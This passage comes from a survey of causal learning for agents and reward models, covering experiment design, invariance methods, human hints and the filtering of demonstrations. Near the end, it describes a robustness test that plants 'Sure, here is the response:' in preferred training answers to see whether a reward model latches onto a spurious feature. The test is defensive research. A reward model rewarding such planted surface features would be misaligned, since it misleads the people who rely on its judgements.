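Noise (σ) was a confounder that improved the graphs and the predictions separately, so the correlation between them is not evidence that better graphs produced better predictions. Across 1,240 trained models, graph error and prediction error had a correlation of 0.59 within comparable groups, but the overall correlation fell from 0.59 to −0.01 when Ghosh held σ fixed. AWM's prediction errors also had a correlation of 0.69 with the errors in graphs that it never received.

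The result for AWM is the more convincing of the two. Ghosh also reports that σ correlated at −0.75 with graph error and −0.48 with prediction error. If all these figures came from the same set of models, controlling for σ with the standard formula would leave a correlation of about 0.4 between the two errors, so the drop to zero must depend on how the study grouped the models.

Ghosh also changed the graphs directly, which gives better evidence of their effect than a correlation does. In 1,200 training runs, otherwise identical models received the true graph, the inferred graph, a deliberately corrupted graph or no graph. Models with the corrupted graph did worse than models with no graph in all six combinations of task and view. In the collision-avoidance task with a full view, the true graph gave an error 25% lower than the inferred graph did. A graph's quality can therefore affect prediction,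 and the correlation may be missing only because the program's graphs differed too little in quality at any given noise level.

A graph helped most when information was missing or wrong. In a stretched version of the two-door room, a model with a graph had about half of AWM's error when only part of the state was visible, but the graph made predictions worse when the full state was visible. When Ghosh swapped which door was open in another test, every model predicted the doors badly, but the graph prevented this mistake from affecting predictions about the agents, where the error was 0.03 with a graph and 2.37 without.

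Varied data had limits too. When Ghosh rearranged the rooms, the models' errors were 1.9 times as large as in the original rooms with σ = 0.01, and 5.3 times as large with σ = 0.99. Part of that difference may arise because the noisier models had smaller errors in the original rooms. Still, an agent that acts randomly can only learn how things work in the places it visits. Too much noise also removes normal behaviour from the data. In the corridor task, models trained with σ between 0.25 and 0.5 were best at predicting nearly expert behaviour, and errors rose steeply at 0.99.

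In these simulations, most of the gain in prediction came from the data. An agent that only needs accurate predictions would do better to gather varied experience than to refine its causal graph, provided it can observe most of the relevant variables.

### Choosing the next experiment

An agent that experiments at random often tests things it already knows. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (Cooper and Velasquez, 2026) trains a small language model to choose experiments instead. At each step, the language model proposes four interventions, and a program tests how much each would improve a copy of the causal model. The program then carries out the best intervention and trains the language model to prefer that one to the worst of the four.

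Rewards for learning shrink as the model improves. In these experiments the average improvement fell about 500-fold, so an agent trained on the size of the reward has to keep revising what it expects. Using only the ranking of the actions avoids this problem. If the improvement from action a at time t is f(t)g(a), where f shrinks over time but stays positive, the ranking doesn't change.

With five variables, the median error was 0.61, compared with 2.08 for reinforcement learning with the same reward and 1.99 for a Bayesian method that estimates which experiment will be most informative. With 30 variables, the average error was 1.95, compared with 5.80 for random experiments. However, Cooper and Velasquez assume that the causal graph is already known, so the method corrects mechanisms but can't remove a false arrow. The program also runs all four candidates in the environment before choosing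 one. That is easy in a simulator, but a laboratory would have to run four experiments for every one that counts towards the budget.

Finding the arrows is harder for language models. *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) compared two of them with the PC algorithm combined with a simple rule for choosing interventions. On a scale where a perfect graph scores 100%, PC scored 42.7%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 31.7% and GPT-5.4 scored 22.9%, compared with 23.6% for a random graph. PC drew too few arrows, while the language models drew too many. Deb and colleagues present these figures as a check on their benchmark, and both language models are now well behind the best.

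Experiments can improve an agent's causal graph without improving its predictions. In *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an agent studies one crystal and then predicts the frequency of another that follows the same hidden rules. With six variables and only past records, GPT-5.2 predicted the frequency correctly 92% of the time, but its graph had an F1 score of 0.47. With a few records and experiments it designed itself, it was correct 80% of the time and its graph scored 0.80. In a four-variable task, a well-chosen series of experiments that GPT-5-mini had not designed itself raised its accuracy from 48% to 90% but made its graph worse.

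Agents in this study usually stopped with about half of their experiments unused, whether or not they had the right answer. When they were wrong, their final hypothesis often contradicted data they had already collected. Adding one step in which GPT-5-mini checked its hypothesis against those data raised its accuracy with four variables from 48% to 60%.

### Costs and dangers

Small effects make experiments expensive. In their test of how language models experiment on a budget, Liu and colleagues use a standard formula for the number of trials in each of two groups that gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size δ when the noise has variance v:

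$$n = \frac{16\,v}{\delta^2}$$

With v = 1, detecting an effect of 0.5 takes 64 trials per group, and detecting an effect of 0.25 takes 256. A fixed procedure screens the variables using observations and then runs one controlled experiment on each candidate. In tests, it found exactly the right causes in 299 of 300 attempts with the usual budget, but in only 60 of 300 with a fifth of that budget.

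Observations can sometimes replace experiments. When Liu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 basic statistical tools, it reached an accuracy that had required a budget 125 times larger without them, mainly by making better use of observations, which use little of the budget. This was possible because the simulated systems have no hidden common causes, and an agent in the real world can't assume that.

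Some experiments are also harmful. An agent testing the arrow from keys to health gets a reward for being in poor health. In a grid world, this can at worst end the episode, but a robot similarly rewarded for low battery charge might run its battery flat. The error-based reward sends an agent to the situations its model predicts least accurately, where it is also least able to foresee damage. De Haan and colleagues note that it may be impossible to put a human driver into dangerous situations to see how they react. Their search by returns avoids this, but it has to let poor policies drive, including one that brakes only when the brake light is on.

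Random actions can also spoil the behaviour under study. If two agents in a corridor must each make ten moves to get past each other, and σ is 0.25, the chance that neither makes a random choice is 0.75<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.3%. Ghosh advises against adding such noise to every action outside a simulator unless there is a separate safety system, and suggests targeted interventions instead. Targeting reduces the number of risky actions, but the agent must then predict which actions are risky, and it may have only its faulty model to predict with.

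## What can be done when the agent cannot experiment?

An agent that learns only from records, or whose experiments would be too dangerous, can't test a doubtful arrow in its causal model. The same records often fit several causal graphs, so the agent needs something else in place of experiments. It could use a second environment, a person who knows why an action was right, a restriction on the model, or a few trial runs of the finished policy. Each helps only if some further assumption is true.

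### Comparing environments

Records from several hospitals, kitchens or game levels can stand in for experiments, because conditions differ between them. If a variable keeps the same relation to its direct causes when other things change, then a set of inputs whose relation to the target differs between environments can't be the complete set of causes. In 2016, Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen turned this idea into a method called invariant causal prediction. For every set S of input variables, it tests whether P<sup>e</sup>(y | x<sub>S</sub>) is the same in every environment e. It then returns only the variables that belong to all the sets that pass:

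$$\hat S = \bigcap \,\{S : S \text{ passes the test}\}$$

If the tests wrongly reject a true hypothesis 5% of the time, the true set of causes passes 95% of the time. Whenever it passes, every variable in the result is a real cause. This guarantee assumes that the target's mechanism is the same in all the environments and that there are no hidden confounders.

Testing sets of variables makes little sense for images, where the variables are pixels. Invariant risk minimisation, which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, instead learns a representation Φ, a set of features computed from the input. It looks for features on which a single predictor w is the best possible in every environment:

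$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{w'} R^e(w' \circ \Phi) \;\text{ for every } e$$

R<sup>e</sup> is the average error in environment e. Checking the condition means solving a separate optimisation problem for each environment, so in practice a program fixes w at 1 and adds a penalty:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_e \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left( \frac{d}{dw} R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \Big|_{w=1} \right)^2 \right]$$

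The penalty is zero if scaling all the predictions slightly up or down would not reduce the error in any environment. The number λ sets how much the penalty counts.

Both methods depend on the environments differing in the right way. In the earlier example, X<sub>1</sub> causes Y, Y causes X<sub>2</sub>, and all the noise terms have variance 1. Suppose we have unlimited data from two training environments that differ in only one way.

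| Difference between the environments | Invariant causal prediction returns | Invariant risk minimisation uses |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of X<sub>1</sub> | X<sub>1</sub> | X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub> |
| Noise in X<sub>2</sub> | nothing | X<sub>1</sub> |

When only the variance of X<sub>1</sub> differs between environments, a weight of one half on each variable is best in both. That predictor has a lower error than the causal one, so invariant risk minimisation selects it. The predictor then fails badly if X<sub>2</sub> later becomes pure noise. Invariant causal prediction accepts both {X<sub>1</sub>} and {X<sub>1</sub>, X<sub>2</sub>} and returns their intersection, {X<sub>1</sub>}.

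If the noise in X<sub>2</sub> instead rises from 1 to 3, the best weight on X<sub>2</sub> falls from 1/2 to 1/4. No predictor that uses X<sub>2</sub> is then best in both environments, so invariant risk minimisation drops X<sub>2</sub>. But the distribution of Y is the same in both, so the empty set also passes the test and invariant causal prediction returns nothing. This mistake avoids naming a false cause, but it gives the agent no causes to use. It may help explain why the causal discovery algorithms that Nastl and Hardt tried on real data rarely returned any causes.

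Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) report in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* that methods of this kind have not consistently beaten ordinary training in fair comparisons on standard benchmarks. They prove that a predictor that is optimal in every training environment will also be optimal in new ones if the training environments cover every combination of causal and spurious factors. Nobody can check this condition with only a few environments.

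Vuong and colleagues also argue that such methods can do harm by removing information that the predictor needs. If a car trains in a town with many pedestrians and on a motorway with almost none, a method that makes the features look alike in both places may remove the information about pedestrians. Ensembles, which average several models or several stages of one model's training, have clearly beaten ordinary training. According to their analysis, this is because averaging helps to preserve the causal information. Their own method, which aligns environments only within subspaces of the representation, did best in all their experiments.

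More environments do not help if they all contain the same spurious correlation. Cheng and Li (2026), in *Causal-Driven Feature Evaluation for Cross-Domain Image Classification*, point out that a feature can be stable because all the images share a type of background, a camera or a processing step. They therefore divide a model's internal representation into segments and intervene on them. They test whether a segment is necessary by overwriting it with values from other images and checking whether correct answers become wrong. They test whether it is sufficient by keeping it and overwriting everything else.

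Cheng and Li report better accuracy in new environments, but these interventions change the model's representation, not the world. If cows stood on grass in every training environment, a classifier could rely on the grass. Overwriting the segment that encodes grass would then make its correct answers wrong, and the method would wrongly identify grass as a cause.

### Asking people what matters

A person who demonstrates a task usually knows which parts of the scene matter. One way to get at this knowledge is to record where the person looks. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, used an eye tracker while people played 15 Atari games and drove in a simulator. They turned the gaze points into a mask g, which is bright where the person was looking around that moment, and added a term to the usual imitation loss:

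$$L = L_{\text{imitation}} + \lambda\, \| A(o) - g \|^2$$

A(o) is a map of where the network is most active when given the image o. The extra term pushes this activity towards the places where the person looked. The agent needs gaze data only during training.

The gaze term raised scores over plain imitation by an average of 13.0% on the ordinary games and 27.1% on versions that displayed the previous action on the screen. But in 11 of the 15 games, an agent trained with gaze on the version with the misleading display still scored lower than plain imitation did on the ordinary version. In the driving simulator, the improvement was about 8% on both familiar and new routes, based on one trained model per method.

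The method assumes that misleading features do not affect the expert's gaze. Banayeeanzade and colleagues acknowledge that even experts get distracted, and a driver who glances at the brake light would direct the network towards it. Gaze also shows where to look but not when, so they did not design the method for the copycat problem, in which an imitator repeats the expert's previous action.

Teachers can also point out the relevant objects directly. In Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues' *CIVIL* (2025), a person attaches printed markers to the objects that matter and describes the task aloud while demonstrating it. A vision model finds these objects in the camera images, and a program blacks out everything else. The robot learns its policy from the blacked-out images. A second network learns to compute the same features from the full images, so the robot can later work without markers or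 instructions.

In one simulated task, a robot arm had to pick up a red block. In the demonstrations, the block was always on the left or right of the table. When the block was in the middle, the arm succeeded almost every time after 120 demonstrations, while every other method tested succeeded less than 20% of the time.

Knowing the right object can't explain all of this gain, because one of the competing methods also received the outline of the red block. Dai and colleagues also gave their robot the block's exact position, and used extra images of randomly arranged scenes labelled with that position. These labels may have taught it to locate a block anywhere on the table. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the masking.

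This method depends on the teacher naming everything that matters. In another task, the arm had to open a drawer if a light bulb was on and move a sliding door if it was off. If the teacher forgot to mention the bulb, the program would black it out, and the robot could not learn the rule. A forgotten object does more harm than a stray glance does in the gaze method, because the gaze term only discourages the network from using a part of the image.

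For rewards learned from preferences, the missing information is why someone preferred one attempt to another. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, add a short reason to each comparison, such as "the cube is larger". Their method, ReCouPLe, represents an attempt τ as a list of numbers φ(τ), and a language model turns the reason into another list ψ. The program splits φ into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a remainder:

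$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi \cdot \psi}{\|\psi\|^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_{\perp} = \phi - \phi_{\parallel}$$

Suppose each attempt were described by only two numbers, size and colour, and the stated reason pointed along size. If the preferred attempt is (2, 1) and the other is (1, 0), their parts along the reason differ by 1 in size, and their remainders differ by 1 in colour. Training makes the difference in size explain the preference. The strict version of the method also pushes the rewards from the two remainders to be equal. A looser version only requires the stated reason to account for more of the preference than the remainder does.

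Hwang and colleagues tested this with two simulated tasks in which a robot pushes an object. In the first task, the preferred attempts always had a blue background and the rest had a grey one. The colours were reversed in the second. The table shows how often each reward model chose the right attempt after the backgrounds were swapped.

| Reward model | Push | Push with a wall |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, one task | 23.3% | 11.3% |
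| Standard, both tasks | 36.7% | 22.7% |
| ReCouPLe, strict | 71.3% | 76.0% |
| ReCouPLe, looser | 79.3% | 90.0% |

Guessing would score 50%, so the standard models had mostly learned to prefer a background. Training on both tasks helped a little, because the background had opposite meanings in the two tasks, but adding reasons helped much more.

How training uses the reasons also matters. In a test with cubes whose size and colour were correlated, a rival method used the reasons only in an extra training term that taught it to score the preferred attempt higher on the stated reason. After a colour swap, its accuracy was 62%, compared with 82% for the strict version of ReCouPLe and 60% with no reasons. When only a quarter of the comparisons came with a reason, ReCouPLe still reached 78%.

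In all these tests, a program wrote the reasons from the true reward, so they were never wrong. People may give a reason that sounds sensible but is not why they made their choice. ReCouPLe would then tie the reward to the wrong feature. Hwang and colleagues list unreliable reasons as a limitation and have not yet tested the method outside simulation.

### Restricting what the model can use

Other remedies change the model or its training objective, like the penalty for needless searches and the corrected memory embeddings used for language-model agents. The simplest is to hide parts of the input at random. A method called OREO groups an image's pixels into rough objects, then hides whole objects during training, because hiding single pixels would leave most of a brake light visible. A network that relied on only one object would fail whenever that object was hidden, so it has to learn to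 use others too.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues compared OREO with their own gaze-based method on the same games. In the ordinary games, each method improved on plain imitation by 13.0%. In the games with the misleading display, OREO improved on it by 11.3% and the gaze-based method by 27.1%. Combining the two methods gave improvements of 21.9% in the ordinary games and 29.3% in those with the misleading display.

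A likely reason is that random hiding treats causes and distractions alike. It is meant to make the network use many objects, and so depend less on the misleading one. But when the brake light is visible, using it still lowers the training error, so training doesn't teach the network to ignore it. If the program groups a distraction with a real cause, it also hides them together, so the network can't learn to use one without the other.

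If developers already know what the misleading feature is, as they do in the copycat problem, they can try to remove it. Removing all information about the expert's previous action would go too far, because the next action is usually similar. Wen and colleagues therefore remove only what the next action doesn't also reveal. Their policy has an encoder, which turns observations into features e<sub>t</sub>, and a decoder, which turns the features into an action. A third network, the adversary, tries to work out the previous action a<sub>t−1</sub> from the features and the correct next action a<sub>t</sub>. The encoder learns to make this as hard as possible, or in other words to maximise the conditional entropy

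$$H(a_{t-1} \mid e_t, a_t)$$

Because the adversary also receives the next action as input, removing information that the two actions share does not help the encoder. A further penalty limits the total information that passes from the encoder to the decoder. The table gives the average reward on four of the six simulated robots in the study.

| Robot | Plain imitation | With the copycat remedy | Expert |
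|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 820 | 1,250 | 1,336 |
| Walker2d | 592 | 1,296 | 2,428 |
| Hopper | 293 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| Humanoid | 565 | 671 | 4,963 |

On Hopper, a version with the adversary but without the further penalty more than doubled the reward, to 683, even though its error in predicting the expert's next action on new demonstrations rose about tenfold. A developer who chose the policy with the lower error would have picked the copycat. Asking the expert was still better when possible. On Walker2d, DAgger earned a reward of only 701 after 100 queries to the expert, but 2,170 after 1,000.

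The remedy assumes that the previous action misleads the policy. If a camera angle misleads it instead, the adversary will target the wrong feature. Torne and colleagues found that modern diffusion policies depend on earlier actions less than experts do, so the remedy may help them little. Even in 2020, Wen and colleagues found that it did not significantly improve policies that learned from images.

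Many features of an answer, such as its length or a flattering tone, can mislead a language model's reward model, and developers can't list them all. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate out these features without a list. Its model, CausalRM, splits its representation of an answer into a "causal" part and a "non-causal" part and computes the reward from the causal part alone. An adversary is trained to predict people's preferences from the non-causal part, and CausalRM is trained to prevent this. Two more terms in the training objective limit how much information the causal part holds and require both parts together to preserve the original representation.

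Researchers tested CausalRM by planting the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in the training data. In the test data, the phrase was equally common in both. Compared with training on clean data, this lowered a standard reward model's accuracy by 11.4 percentage points and CausalRM's by 1.7. On datasets from other sources, the drops were 5.8 and 1.1 points. The benefit was smaller without a planted phrase. CausalRM judged 72.3% of ordinary dialogue pairs correctly, compared with 70.6% for the standard model.

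These results show that CausalRM relied less on the phrase, but its objective doesn't define what counts as a cause. The adversary removes everything that predicts preferences from the non-causal part, including the planted phrase. Only the limit on information discourages the causal part from keeping the phrase. Another method that uses such a limit without splitting the representation lost 4.0 points, so the limit may account for much of the improvement. CausalRM therefore seems to depend on the real reasons for a preference predicting it with less information than the spurious ones do. If a phrase appeared in every preferred answer and no rejected one, it would predict preferences with the least information, and the model would probably treat it as causal.

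### Removing misleading demonstrations

Instead of changing how a robot learns, developers can change which demonstrations it learns from. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, do this by tracing a policy's successes and failures back to individual demonstrations. They run the trained policy m times and record a return R of 1 for each success and −1 for each failure. Each demonstration ξ then gets the score

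$$\text{score}(\xi) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} R_i \, I(\xi, i)$$

I(ξ, i) estimates how much more likely the actions in run i would become if demonstration ξ counted for slightly more in training. Influence functions compute this estimate from the network's gradients, without retraining the policy with each demonstration left out in turn. Suppose a demonstration has an influence of 3 on each of 14 failed runs and 1 on each of 11 successful ones. Its score is (11 − 42)/25 = −1.24, which makes it a candidate for removal.

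One experiment with this method used a real robot arm that had to take a book from a shelf. The arm had to pull the book out vertically if another book lay on top of it, and horizontally otherwise. The demonstrations showed both movements equally often, but most of the horizontal ones had a white background. In tests with a white background, the robot often pulled horizontally even when there was a book on top, which made that book fall. It succeeded in 44% of 25 trials. After the program removed the demonstrations with the lowest scores and the robot trained again, the robot succeeded in 84%.

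Demo-SCORE, a rival method, trains classifiers to tell scenes in successful runs from scenes in failed ones, and keeps the demonstrations that look like successes. The failed runs had a book on top, so the classifiers apparently linked failure to the stacked book, when the cause was the policy's response to the white background. Filtering this way tends to remove demonstrations with a stacked book, which are the ones that show the vertical movement. Agia and colleagues avoid this mistake by asking which demonstrations led the robot to act as it did, rather than what the failures looked like.

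Methods that judge demonstrations by apparent quality, such as smoothness and consistency, favoured the horizontal pull and also brought almost no improvement. In another test, two thirds of the demonstrations showed a box being put away by sliding and the rest by lifting, and the robot learned only to slide. When Agia and colleagues changed how the weight was distributed inside the box, sliding stopped working and the robot failed every time. Demo-SCORE couldn't be used because it needs some successes to learn from. The influence scores needed only the failures, and using the scores to choose demonstrations raised the success rate to between 84% and 88%.

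This approach comes closest to an experiment, because somebody has to run the policy and record the results. But the robot doesn't choose what to test, so the runs reveal a spurious correlation only under conditions where it causes failures. If every test of the book task had used an uncluttered shelf, the horizontal pulls would have scored well.

The demonstrations must also include some that break the correlation. If no one had ever pulled a book out vertically in front of a white background, removing horizontal pulls could weaken the link between background and movement, but the robot would still have no example of the right action in that setting. Removing data can also make the policy worse, as leaving out almost any of the demonstrations did on one simulated task.
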